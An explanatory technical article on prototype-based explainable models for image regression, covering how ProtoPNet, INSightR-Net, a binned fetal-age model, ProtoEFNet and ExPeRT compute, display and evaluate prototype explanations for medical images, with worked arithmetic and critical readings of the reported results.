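# Prototype-based explanations for image regression models: how they are computed, shown and tested

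## What a prototype explanation of an image regression model consists of

Image regression means predicting a continuous number from an image, such as a person's age from a brain scan or the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Deep neural networks can do this accurately, but an ordinary network outputs only the number. A prototype-based model computes the number from a few of its training examples and outputs those examples along with it.

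Suppose a model of this kind puts a fetal head scan at 30.5 weeks of pregnancy because the scan resembles three training images labelled 28, 30 and 33 weeks. The model gives these examples weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the prediction is the weighted sum of their labels:

0.2 × 28 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 33 = 5.6 + 15.0 + 9.9 = 30.5 weeks

A clinician would see the scan, the three examples with their labels and weights, and usually a coloured overlay marking the matching areas on each picture. Anyone can redo the arithmetic that combines the labels and weights, but the weights themselves are harder to check because the network computes them by comparing lists of numbers rather than the pictures.

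Each example represents a prototype, a learned point in the model's internal feature space that is tied to a training image or part of one. Each prototype has a number, called the prototype label, which may differ from the true age of the fetus in the picture. The prototype weight is its share in the final prediction. Hesse and Namburete (2022), in *INSightR-Net*, used a weighted mean of prototype labels to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and Hesse, Dinsdale and Namburete (2023), in *Prototype Learning for Explainable Brain Age Prediction*, used one to estimate age from brain scans of adults and fetuses. Both models take most of their components from ProtoPNet, a classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That* to sort photographs of birds into species.

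### From pixels to latent patches

ProtoPNet starts with a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over the picture in many layers. Over these layers, the grid of positions gets coarser and the list of numbers at each position gets longer. The network turns a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values, into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.

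The list of numbers in one cell is a latent patch. Each photograph has 49 latent patches, and each patch corresponds roughly to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The numbers are not labelled, but Hesse and Namburete suggest that a latent patch from a retinal photograph could encode the optic disc or the presence of tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Training does not require any patch to match something a doctor would recognise.

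Many ordinary networks average all the cells of the grid and compute the answer from that average. ProtoPNet replaces the averaging step with a layer of prototypes.

### How ProtoPNet scores an image

Chen and colleagues gave each of the 200 bird species ten prototypes, 2,000 in all. Each is a list of numbers of the same length as a latent patch, so the model can compare the two directly. Because it stands for one latent patch of a training image, it is a patch prototype. (Some regression models use whole-image prototypes, which stand for the full grid.)

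The comparison begins with distances. In the description given by *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), the prototype slides over the grid. At each cell the model subtracts the prototype from the latent patch number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. That gives 49 squared distances per prototype, which the model then turns into similarities:

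similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here d is the squared distance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and an exact match gives 9.2. The similarity has no natural unit and rises steeply as the distance approaches zero.

The model keeps only the largest of the 49 similarities. This is the prototype's similarity score for the image, which measures how strongly the prototype's pattern occurs somewhere in the picture. The rest of the calculation ignores where the pattern occurs and how many times. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on such models, lists the inability to count occurrences among their limits. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against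 a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

For each species, the last layer multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results. The model predicts the species with the highest total. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a woodpecker head prototype and the wing 4.392 against a wing prototype. A prototype starts with weight 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other, and training later adjusts these weights. With the starting weights, the two matches would add 10.891 to the woodpecker's total and subtract about 5.4 from the total of each of the other 199 species.

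Using prototypes reduced ProtoPNet's accuracy little, if at all. Across six underlying networks, it scored between 3.5 percentage points below and 2.9 points above the same network without prototypes. These results are for classifying photographs cropped to the bird.

### Three stages of training

Training begins with the last layer frozen. Gradient descent (repeated small corrections that reduce the error) adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together to minimise the classification error, a cluster term and a separation term. Minimising the cluster term shrinks the smallest distance between any of a training image's latent patches and any prototype of its own species. Minimising the separation term increases the smallest distance between any of those patches and any prototype of a different species. Together, the two terms make patches typical of a species gather around that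 species' prototypes in the feature space.

Before projection, a prototype is an abstract point with no corresponding picture. In projection, the training program searches all the training images of the prototype's species for the latent patch nearest to the prototype, then replaces the prototype with that patch. The prototype is now identical to the features of one cell in a known photograph, which the model can show. An earlier prototype network needed a separate decoder to draw its prototypes, and Chen and colleagues report that the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural images.

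Projection changes the model, so it could also change the predictions. Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how much it changes the species totals. Under several assumptions, including that no prototype moves far, projection lowers the correct species' total by at most m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per species and δ, between 0 and 1, helps set the limits on how far they may move. It raises any wrong species' total by no more than the same amount. A correct prediction therefore stays the same if the top two totals differ by at least twice this bound. This condition is demanding because the product inside the logarithm never falls below 2. With ten prototypes per species, the bound is at least 6.9, so the guarantee covers only images with a gap of nearly 14 or more. In practice, the protection comes mostly from the cluster term, which keeps real patches close to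 the prototypes so that projection moves the prototypes only a little.

The last stage tunes only the weights of the last layer. A penalty pushes the weights connecting each prototype to species other than its own towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the model to depend less on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B". Training can repeat the three stages. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes essentially the same procedure for ProtoPool, a later classifier in which species share prototypes.

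### Similarity heatmaps, and why there are two

The 49 similarities that ProtoPNet computes for a prototype form a 7 by 7 grid showing where the photograph matches it well. To make a similarity heatmap, the program enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph and lays it over the photograph in colour. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) specifies cubic interpolation for the enlargement, which fits smooth curves between neighbouring values. The heatmap looks smooth because it has been enlarged, but its 50,176 coloured pixels still contain only 49 measurements.

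ProtoPNet also draws a box, the smallest rectangle containing every pixel whose value is at or above the 95th percentile of the map. About 2,500 pixels pass that threshold, the area of a 50 by 50 square. Because the threshold is relative to the map itself, even a poor match gets a box, and only the similarity score shows how good the match is.

The program makes two heatmaps for every prototype it displays. The first marks the area of the new image that best matches the prototype. The second marks the prototype's place in its training photograph, because the prototype stands for only one cell and a reader who sees the whole photograph cannot tell which. To make the second map, the program runs the training photograph through the network and computes its similarities to the prototype. After projection, this map peaks at the cell the prototype came from, where the distance is zero. The map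 never changes, so the program can store and reuse it. Side by side, the two maps show that *this* part of the new image looks like *that* part of the old one, as in ProtoPNet's title. Hesse and Namburete show the same pair of maps for their regression model, enlarged from a 9 by 9 grid.

All of this assumes that a cell of the grid describes the pixels underneath it, which Xu-Darme and colleagues dispute.

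### How saliency maps differ

Saliency maps are also coloured overlays, and people easily confuse them with similarity heatmaps. A saliency map estimates how much each pixel affects the model's output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented an early version for image classifiers. This method works backwards through a trained network from a class score to the pixels and computes the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. In a model that predicts age, the predicted age would replace the class score. Raw gradients give noisy pictures, and *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) traces a series of refinements. The best known is Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the network's last feature maps, producing smoother, coarser heatmaps.

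Saliency methods are post hoc, meaning that they are applied to a model after training. They need no change to the model or its training, but their maps play no part in producing the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues cite tests in which many saliency methods gave similar maps even after the network's weights were randomised, so those maps could hardly have reflected what the network had learned.

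Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who adapted ProtoPNet to estimate fetal age, note in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that saliency maps show where a model focused in an image but not what it focused on. Even a good map that marks the cerebellum in a fetal scan does not show whether the cerebellum resembled one at 28 weeks or one at 33, whereas a prototype supplies a case to compare it with.

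A similarity heatmap shows how close parts of an image are to one prototype, but it does not show how those pixels affect the predicted number. If the prototype has a weight of 0.02, even a strong match, shown as a bright area on the heatmap, has almost no effect on the prediction.

### The claim of interpretability by design

The case for building such models is about policy as much as engineering. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should build models that are interpretable in the first place. Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, claim that the explanations from their network, ProtoPNet, are "actually used during classification", whereas post hoc methods construct theirs afterwards.

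Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The first two reasons are firmer than the third, because they follow from the architecture and anyone can confirm them by reading the code. Whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on what a given network learned from its training images. An ordinary deep network also turns the pixels into latent patches, and it is as opaque here as in any other model. The design therefore shows how the prediction is calculated from the similarity scores, but not why two patches come out as similar.

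Researchers still describe prototype networks as interpretable, though often with reservations. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish, Chen, Rudin and colleagues (2025) call them the dominant interpretable type in computer vision and say that users can inspect the prototypes to find undesirable concepts. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin (2026) credits them with inherent interpretability but complains that prototypes converge on redundant features. Schlinge and colleagues count intrinsic interpretability as a key advantage but judge the models not reliable enough for AI-assisted decisions. All of this work is about classifiers.

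### Why classes do not carry over to continuous values

ProtoPNet depends on classes at nearly every step. During training, the cluster term pulls an image towards prototypes of its own class, and the separation term pushes it away from prototypes of other classes. Projection searches only images of the prototype's own class. The last layer starts with positive weights between each prototype and its own class, and negative weights between the prototype and other classes.

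Continuous labels don't sort images into natural classes. If the labels are ages in days, a scan taken at 211 days may have no exact match in the training set, and its nearest neighbours, at 210 and 212 days, would count as different classes. The separation term would then push apart images that look almost the same and should lie close together. Hesse and Namburete therefore replaced the same-class criterion with a maximum difference between labels, set at half a grade on their five-point scale of eye disease. Hesse and colleagues went further and trained their model to make distances in feature space proportional to differences in age.

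One workaround is to cut the range into bins and treat each bin as a class. Ordinary classification training then ignores the order of the bins. Hesse and Namburete point out that, for a true grade of 1, it penalises predictions of 2 and 4 equally. Neighbouring bins also share features. Nicolson and colleagues split 13 to 42 weeks of pregnancy into 13 bins, most about two weeks wide, and expected that a prototype useful for one bin would be useful for the next. They therefore dropped the separation term and the rule tying each prototype to one class. In the trained model, single prototypes often contributed to several adjacent bins.

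Their model still outputs a bin, such as 18–20 weeks, so its explanation is a set of weighted similarities in favour of that bin, with no sum like the 30.5 weeks in the opening example. Producing such a sum also requires a last layer that gives each prototype a number instead of a class, keeps the weights non-negative, and divides the weighted sum by the total weight to get an average.

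## Models that compare patches of images

Hesse and Namburete built an averaging layer of this kind for INSightR-Net in 2022. Their model was the first in a line of patch-based designs for continuous labels. *ProtoEFNet* (Ghamary, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended these designs to ultrasound videos of the heart. The binned fetal-age model is closer to ProtoPNet.

### Cutting the ages into bins

Nicolson and colleagues started from ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs. They added two small layers, and the resulting network turns an ultrasound image into a 7 by 7 grid of latent patches, each with 128 numbers. The model has 65 prototypes, five for each of its 13 bins. The last layer adds up weighted similarity scores as in ProtoPNet, but any prototype can contribute to any bin's score.

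ProtoPNet starts its last-layer weights at 1 and −0.5, which only makes sense if each prototype has a class. Nicolson and colleagues instead spread the starting weights evenly between 0 and 1, because they wanted explanations made mostly of evidence for an age rather than against it. As they intended, only one prototype in the trained model had a negative average contribution to any bin.

The trained model was still far too complicated to explain to anyone. With 65 prototypes and 13 bins there are 845 weights, and every prototype affected every bin. The team simplified it by pruning, using a rule that Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound*, wrote out for an early version of the model:

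new weight = w if w ≥ τ, and 0 if w < τ

Here w is a weight in the last layer, and the threshold τ determines how many weights are deleted. As written, the rule also deletes every negative weight, however large its magnitude. A prototype that loses all its weights is removed from the model. The last layer then trains for another 15 epochs (passes through the training images) with the deleted weights held at zero, so that the remaining weights can compensate.

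Most of the weights were unnecessary. At a threshold of 0.20, the average number of prototypes affecting a bin fell from 65 to 7.5 and the error did not change. Above 0.20 the error began to rise. Nicolson and colleagues still chose 0.25, which left 34 prototypes, because they wanted a simpler explanation, partly so that the few examples they planned to show would cover more of the model's output.

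The pruned model had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 6.84 days on held-out images from INTERGROWTH-21st, a study of healthy pregnancies in eight countries that also supplied the training images. The MAE was 7.66 days on INTERBIO-21st, a study of different women, some at high risk of poor fetal growth because of malnutrition or infection. This 12 per cent increase is modest for such a change of population. The 65 INTERBIO-21st images that the team later gave to sonographers happened to be harder, with an MAE of 9.42 days.

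Binning limits how low these errors can go. If the estimate is the middle of a two-week bin, even a model that always picks the right bin will be off by 3.5 days on average. Nicolson and colleagues didn't report results for an ordinary network trained on the same bins, so their figures show that the model works but not whether the prototypes made it less accurate.

### INSightR-Net: deriving the weighted mean

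INSightR-Net grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (healthy) to 4 (most severe). It has 50 patch prototypes, whose labels stay fixed during training. Hesse and Namburete added 1 to every grade to avoid negative labels, then spaced the prototype labels evenly from 0.1 to 5.9 (−0.9 to 4.9 on the original scale). The labels extend past the real grades because the prediction is a weighted mean of the labels, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest. If the labels stopped at 0 and 4, the model could predict a 4 only by giving all the weight to prototypes labelled 4.

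The last layer has one adjustable number θⱼ per prototype. Let lⱼ be the prototype label and sⱼ the similarity score, and let Σⱼ mean adding up over all the prototypes. The prediction is then

ŷ = Σⱼ sⱼθⱼ² / Σⱼ (sⱼθⱼ² / lⱼ)

This doesn't look like an average of labels, but a substitution turns it into one. Let rⱼ = θⱼ² / lⱼ, so that θⱼ² = rⱼlⱼ. The top of the fraction becomes Σⱼ sⱼrⱼlⱼ and the bottom becomes Σⱼ sⱼrⱼ. Writing wⱼ for the product sⱼrⱼ gives

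ŷ = Σⱼ wⱼlⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

This is the same weighted mean as in the fetal example, except that the weights there already added up to 1. Here, each prototype's weight is wⱼ divided by the sum of all the w's. Because θⱼ is squared and the shifted labels are all above zero, neither θⱼ nor the division by lⱼ can make a weight negative.

Each prototype's weight depends on its similarity to the image, sⱼ, and on rⱼ, which Hesse and Namburete interpret as the prototype's importance. The similarity changes from image to image, but rⱼ is fixed after training. A prototype can therefore have a large weight because the image resembles it closely or because the model gives it high importance for every image. A display that lists only the final weights doesn't show which of these reasons applies.

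Hesse and Namburete's description of how training starts does not match their formula. They set every θⱼ² to 1 and say this gives every prototype an importance of 1. Under the formula, the importance would be 1 / lⱼ, so the prototype labelled 0.1 would start with 59 times the importance of the one labelled 5.9. Either the description contains a mistake or training starts with a strong bias towards healthy eyes, which the network then has to unlearn.

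### A similarity that favours the closest matches

A weighted mean of 50 labels is a poor explanation if all 50 matter about equally. Hesse and Namburete wanted a few prototypes to dominate, so they replaced ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity with

similarity = 1 / (d / d_max + ε)

As before, d is the squared distance to the nearest latent patch and ε is a small constant. The network's last step maps every feature to a value between 0 and 1, so with 128 features the largest possible squared distance, d_max, is 128.

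A weighted mean depends on the ratios between the similarities, so doubling them all leaves it unchanged. For two equally important prototypes at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.4, ProtoPNet's formula gives similarities of 2.40 and 1.25, so the nearer one gets 1.9 times the weight of the other. With the new formula, ignoring ε, it gets four times the weight. The gap between the two formulas widens at smaller distances, where the best matches are.

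### Shaping the feature space without classes

Training minimises a sum of three terms. The first is the mean squared error between predicted and true grades, which replaces ProtoPNet's classification error. The other two arrange the latent patches and prototypes so that each prototype represents something that occurs in real images.

The cluster loss pulls images towards prototypes with similar labels:

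cluster loss = average over images i of minₖ(dᵢⱼ), using only prototypes j with |lⱼ − yᵢ| < Δ

Here yᵢ is the true label of image i, dᵢⱼ is the smallest squared distance between prototype j and any patch of that image, and minₖ means the average of the k smallest values. Hesse and Namburete set k to 3 and Δ to half a grade. Given how they spaced the labels, eight or nine of the 50 prototypes qualify for any image, and the loss pulls the image towards the nearest three of these. ProtoPNet's version uses only the nearest one. Hesse and Namburete chose several because the prediction is meant to be an average, so an image should have patches close to more than one prototype.

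A prototype that is never among the nearest three gets no pull from this loss and can end up far from every real patch. Projection would then move it a long way and change what it stands for. The prototype-sample-distance loss, which Hesse and Namburete took from an earlier classifier, works from the prototype's side:

prototype-sample-distance loss = −(1/m) Σⱼ log(1 − minᵢ dᵢⱼ / d_max)

For each of the m prototypes, the program finds the nearest image in the current batch of 30. The penalty is zero if that image contains an exact match and grows with the distance to it. In the total, this penalty counts ten times as much as each of the other two terms.

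This model has no equivalent of the separation term, so only the prediction error discourages an image of a healthy eye from matching a prototype labelled 4. As Hesse and Namburete describe it, projection searches the whole training set, whatever the grade, and leaves the prototype's label unchanged. The number beside an example can therefore differ from the grade that the doctors gave that eye, and it always does for the prototype labelled −0.9, which is not a possible grade.

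### How well INSightR-Net grades retinas

Hesse and Namburete tested the model on 6,030 retinal photographs, with equal numbers of each grade. It had an MAE of 0.59 grades, the same as a ResNet-18 without prototypes. After rounding, both models gave the right grade 52 per cent of the time. Always guessing the middle grade would give an MAE of 1.2. The comparison is fair for the last layer because both models began with the same network, already trained to grade these retinas.

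They also measured the sparsity and diversity of the explanations. Sparsity is the number of prototypes needed to reach 80 per cent of the total weight, counting from the largest weight down. A low number is better because a person can only take in a few examples. But a model could get a low number by using the same few prototypes for every image. To guard against this, they measured diversity, which is the number of prototypes that are among the top five for at least 1 per cent of the test images, or about 60 photographs. A high number is better.

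Hesse and Namburete then ran an ablation study, training versions of the model with one or more parts changed. Each result is an average over five trained models.

| Version | MAE (grades) | Sparsity (lower is better) | Diversity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 without prototypes | 0.59 | – | – |
| INSightR-Net | 0.59 | 14.6 | 35.8 |
| With ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity | 0.61 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
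| Without the prototype-sample-distance loss | 0.60 | 15.2 | 31.2 |
| Without the cluster loss | 0.60 | 14.8 | 40.8 |
| Without either loss | 0.60 | 18.7 | 37.6 |
| Cluster loss using only the nearest prototype | 0.60 | 9.9 | 32.0 |

The new similarity function has the clearest support. It cut the number of prototypes needed from 19.2 to 14.6, a statistically significant drop in all five models, and slightly reduced the error. Still, 14.6 prototypes are a lot for one explanation. In Hesse and Namburete's example, the top three account for only 33 per cent of the weight, so two thirds of the prediction comes from prototypes that the reader doesn't see.

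The evidence for the two loss terms is weaker. Dropping the prototype-sample-distance loss lowered diversity from 35.8 to 31.2 but barely changed sparsity. Dropping the cluster loss also hardly changed sparsity, and it raised diversity, though diversity varied a good deal between the five models. Hesse and Namburete instead support the cluster loss with a two-dimensional plot of the feature space, in which the images gathered around prototypes only when the loss was present. Pulling each image towards only its nearest prototype gave the lowest sparsity figure, 9.9, but did so by leaving many prototypes almost unused.

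The MAEs of these versions differ by at most 0.02 grades. If there were a good measure of explanation quality, one could use it to choose between them with almost no loss of accuracy. Sparsity and diversity depend on how many prototypes the model uses, not on what the prototypes show, so a model whose prototypes all showed the black border of the photograph could do well on both. Four years later, Lin still listed the lack of quantitative assessment among the main weaknesses of prototype networks, and proposed new measures of coverage and diversity for bird classifiers.

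### The same model on real ages

Retinal grades are whole numbers, so they are an easy test for a regression model. Hesse and Namburete also tried adding a random offset of up to half a grade to each training label. This makes the labels continuous but adds no finer information about the disease.

INSightR-Net had a better test in 2023, when Hesse and colleagues trained it to predict ages as a comparison for their own newer model. They used 4,290 ultrasound images of fetal brains between 14 and 31 weeks and 561 MRI scans of adults aged 19 to 86. On the fetal images, INSightR-Net had an MAE of 4.22 days, against 4.10 for a ResNet-18 without prototypes, a difference of about three hours that hardly matters. On the adult scans, its MAE was 6.43 years against 5.89, a difference of more than six months, or 9 per cent, though this is less certain because there were so few scans. INSightR-Net had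 matched an ordinary network on retinal images, and it did so again for fetal ages but probably not for adult ages.

The errors of 4.22 days with averaged labels and 6.84 days with binning don't show that averaging works better, because the models used different data. The binned model covers pregnancies up to 42 weeks, and Hesse and colleagues used images cut from 3D scans that they had first aligned and scaled to a common brain size.

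The prototypes were more disappointing than the accuracy. They did not correspond to the parts of the brain that reveal age, and many fell on background or skull. The error of 4.22 days did not reflect this, because the model computes its prediction from lists of numbers, and the prototypes' pictures are used only when a program displays the explanation. If that program attached the wrong training image to every prototype, the MAE would not change. An accuracy table can show whether replacing an ordinary last layer with prototypes makes the predictions worse, and an ablation can show which part of the training affects which metric, but neither tests whether the examples explain anything.

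### ProtoEFNet: prototypes for a beating heart

Ejection fraction is the percentage of blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat. Clinicians usually estimate it by tracing the chamber's outline on ultrasound when it is fullest and when it is emptiest. Estimates by different observers vary by 7.6 to 13.9 per cent. Because the measurement depends on movement, Ghamary and colleagues built a model that takes a 64-frame video clip as input. They also argue that prototypes of a fixed size suit the heart poorly because its wall moves across a broad and varying part of the image.

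ProtoEFNet therefore doesn't look for the single grid cell that best matches a prototype. Its network computes a grid with a time dimension as well as height and width, so that each latent patch describes a small area over a short stretch of the clip. For each prototype, a separate part of the network computes an occurrence map, which gives every patch a value for how relevant it is to that prototype. The model then blends the patches into one list of numbers, using the map as weights:

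fₖ = Σᵤ Mₖ(u) F(u) / Σᵤ Mₖ(u)

F(u) is the latent patch at place and time u, and Mₖ(u) is the value at u of the occurrence map for prototype k. If the map is high along the ventricle wall and near zero elsewhere, fₖ describes the wall. Each prototype here represents a blend of many latent patches from one training clip, rather than a single patch as in INSightR-Net. According to *FeaInfNet* (2023), the chest X-ray classifier XProtoNet had earlier used occurrence maps to learn where each disease appears.

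Blending patches makes the comparison more flexible but adds a step that a reader can't check. The map shows which patches were blended, but the network that produces the map is as hard to interpret as the one that computes the features.

### From cosine similarity to a percentage

The model compares the blend fₖ with the prototype pₖ by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers when one treats them as arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The prediction is again a weighted mean of prototype labels, but the weights come from a softmax, a function that turns any set of scores into positive shares adding up to 1:

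ŷ = Σₖ βₖlₖ, where βₖ = exp(sₖθₖ / τ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢθᵢ / τ)

Here sₖ is the cosine similarity, θₖ is a learned importance that starts at 1, and the temperature τ is 0.2. This τ is not the pruning threshold. The model needs no squared weights or shifted labels, because the exponential function is always positive.

The low temperature keeps the explanation short. Suppose one of the model's 40 prototypes matches a clip perfectly, with a similarity of 1, while the other 39 have a similarity of 0 and all importances are 1. The perfect match would get under 7 per cent of the weight at a temperature of 1, but 79 per cent at 0.2. The other 39 would still share 21 per cent, because a softmax share never reaches zero, so Ghamary and colleagues slightly overstate the effect when they write that the low temperature ensures dissimilar prototypes contribute nothing.

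### Bringing back separation

Ghamary and colleagues kept both of INSightR-Net's extra loss terms and rewrote them for cosine similarity. The cluster loss pulls each clip towards its three most similar prototypes among those labelled within 5 percentage points of its ejection fraction. This did not separate failing hearts from vigorous ones well enough in the feature space. Even the prototypes at opposite ends of the scale, labelled 15 and 86 per cent, had a cosine similarity of about 0.7.

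They added a term called the prototype angular separation loss. For every pair of prototypes whose labels differ by more than 5 points, it charges a penalty based on angular similarity:

penalty = −log(1 − AS), where AS = 1 − angle / π

Substituting the second formula into the first gives a penalty of −log(angle / π). The penalty is zero for prototypes pointing in opposite directions, 0.69 at a right angle, and about 1.4 at 46 degrees, where the cosine is 0.7. It grows without limit as the angle approaches zero. The loss averages the penalty over the pairs that qualify.

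The new loss avoids the problem that ProtoPNet's separation term has with continuous labels, because it acts only on prototypes and ignores pairs whose labels are within 5 points of each other. However, it treats prototypes 6 points apart the same as prototypes 70 points apart, so any low-to-high order in the feature space has to come from the cluster loss and the prediction error.

Projection is stricter than in INSightR-Net. The program searches only clips whose ejection fraction is within 5 points of the prototype label. It replaces the prototype with the most similar blend it finds, and the label with the ejection fraction of the clip it came from, so an example marked 60 per cent shows a heart that someone measured at 60 per cent. The labels start out evenly spaced from 10 to 90 per cent. Since projection comes in the last epoch, the network has little or no training left to adjust to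 the new ones.

### How ProtoEFNet compares

The dataset for ProtoEFNet, EchoNet-Dynamic, contains 10,036 heart ultrasound videos, all taken from the same angle. On the test set, ProtoEFNet had an MAE of 4.07 percentage points. Its black-box counterpart, an ordinary video network, had an MAE of 4.10 when Ghamary and colleagues reran it. Both models had an F1 score of 78 for detecting ejection fractions under 40 per cent, a strong sign of heart failure. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect.

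CoReEcho, a model without built-in explanations, had the lowest error in the comparison at 3.90. Ghamary and colleagues suggest that more training and tuning could narrow the gap, but did not test this. The models also differ in the number of frames they use and how they sample them, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Ghamary and colleagues left out INSightR-Net because adapting it to video would have changed its core design. These results don't show whether occurrence maps work better than single patches.

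The ablation offers little support for the new loss. On the validation set, adding it lowered the MAE from 4.23 to 4.20 and raised the F1 score from 77.7 to 79.6, averaged over five training runs. But the MAE typically varied by 0.06 to 0.11 from run to run, and the F1 score by more than 2 points, so both improvements could easily be chance. The difference of 0.03 points between ProtoEFNet and its black-box counterpart could easily be chance too, so it is good evidence that the prototypes did little harm, but not that they helped.

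Removing the prototype-sample-distance loss made diversity clearly worse in INSightR-Net. In ProtoEFNet, removing it improved both sparsity and diversity, but the predictions got worse and some prototypes drifted away from all the training clips. Sparsity and diversity can therefore improve even when some prototypes lose their link to real hearts.

Ghamary and colleagues call the explanations faithful, citing a clip with an ejection fraction of 13 per cent, for which prototypes labelled around 60 had no influence. But this follows almost entirely from the arithmetic of a weighted mean, so any accurate model of this type would show much the same. If the lowest label is about 10, the weighted mean of the labels can be 13 only if prototypes labelled 60 have at most 6 per cent of the weight.

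The ProtoEFNet paper also shows that the model's heatmaps fall on the ventricle wall and the heart valves, whereas a Grad-CAM map for CoReEcho is more diffuse and spills onto the background. However, EchoNet-Dynamic includes outlines of the left ventricle, and one of ProtoEFNet's training losses penalised any activity in the occurrence maps outside these outlines. The heatmaps therefore land on the ventricle at least partly because of this loss. That may well be good design, but it makes their position weak evidence that the model would learn to use those regions without the outlines.

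## Models that compare whole images

INSightR-Net scores each prototype by its single best match in the image. This works for a sign of disease that is either present or absent, such as a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Ageing changes the adult brain more gradually and over a wider area, as the ventricles (fluid-filled spaces) widen and the tissue around them shrinks. A 25-year-old's brain and a 70-year-old's have the same structures in different proportions, so a patch from the edge of a ventricle could closely match a patch in both.

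Hesse and colleagues argue that patch prototypes suit regression poorly for this reason, and their own model, ExPeRT, uses 100 whole-image prototypes instead. The distance between a new image and a prototype depends on every part of the brain.

The network is a ResNet-18 with two small layers added at the end. It turns a fetal ultrasound image of 160 by 160 pixels into a 5 by 5 grid with 512 numbers in each cell, so a fetal prototype consists of 25 latent patches, or 12,800 numbers. Adult MRI slices are slightly longer and give a 5 by 6 grid. The prototype labels are evenly spaced over the range of ages in the training set and, as in INSightR-Net, never change. Projection occurs every 25 epochs, and the program saves the model only right after a projection, so every prototype in a saved model can be shown as a real image.

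### Making distance proportional to age difference

INSightR-Net's cluster loss pulls an image towards prototypes with similar labels, but nothing in that model sets how far the image should be from the others. ExPeRT's metric loss sets a target for every distance:

metric loss = Σₖ wₖ × | s dₖ − |lₖ − y| |

Here y is the true age, lₖ is the label of prototype k, and dₖ is the distance between the image and that prototype in feature space. The learned number s converts feature distances into days or years. Each term is zero when the scaled distance s dₖ equals the age difference.

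A scan of a 40-year-old and a prototype labelled 42 differ by 2 years, so their scaled distance should be 2. Training pulls them together if the distance is 5 and pushes them apart if it is 1. This rule therefore has the same role as ProtoPNet's cluster and separation terms, but doesn't need classes.

The weight wₖ is largest for prototypes labelled close to the true age and falls to about 0.05 for distant ones. Distant prototypes get less weight because the features of real images probably lie on a curved surface, and the relevant distance is measured along it. A straight line approximates that distance well between nearby points but can be far too short between distant ones. The small remaining weight stops the surface from folding back on itself and putting a 20-year-old next to an 80-year-old.

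Hesse and colleagues adapted this loss from *Regression Metric Loss* (Chao, Zhang and Yan, 2022), which applied it to pairs of training images and had no prototypes. The earlier model predicts from the training images nearest to the new one, so it has to store the features of the whole training set. It also depends on large batches, which take up too much memory when the images are big. Hesse and colleagues avoid both problems by learning 100 prototypes.

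The results of Chao and colleagues suggest that arranging the feature space this way need not reduce accuracy. When they estimated bone age from X-rays, their MAE was 6.44 months, against 6.58 for the same network trained only to minimise the absolute error. The new loss improved the arrangement only slightly. On average, a test image differed from its five nearest training images by 8.61 months of bone age with the new loss and 8.80 without it, so the ordinary network had already placed images of similar bone age close together.

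### Matching patches by optimal transport

The metric loss requires a single distance between two images, but each image is a set of 25 patches. ExPeRT computes this distance with optimal transport, a method for pairing up the members of two sets so that the total difference within pairs is as small as possible. Averaging the patches first would discard their positions, and comparing the two grids cell by cell would give misleading distances whenever the same structure falls in different cells.

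Suppose each image had only two patches. The cost matrix lists the feature distance between every patch of the new image and every patch of the prototype:

| | Prototype, left patch | Prototype, right patch |
|---|---|---|
| New image, left patch | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| New image, right patch | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Each patch makes up half of its image, and the matching must use all of both images. Pairing left with left and right with right gives a total of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50. The crossed pairing gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The distance between the images is the smaller total, 0.40.

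In this solution, the left patch of the new image is not paired with its closest match. Both patches of the new image are closest to the prototype's left patch, but pairing both with it would leave the prototype's right patch unmatched. For a fetal image, ExPeRT solves the same problem with a 25-by-25 cost matrix, once for each prototype.

Finding the exact solution is slow, so ExPeRT uses an approximation that can split a patch among several partners. It first gives each pair the value exp(−cost / 0.1), which is larger for pairs with a lower cost. It then applies the Sinkhorn algorithm, rescaling the rows and columns of the resulting table in turn, up to 25 times, until they add up to the right totals. In the small example, 73 per cent of each patch goes to its crossed partner and 27 per cent to the other, and the distance is 0.43 instead of 0.40. The approximation is closer to the exact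 result when the costs differ more. Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can train the network through the matching.

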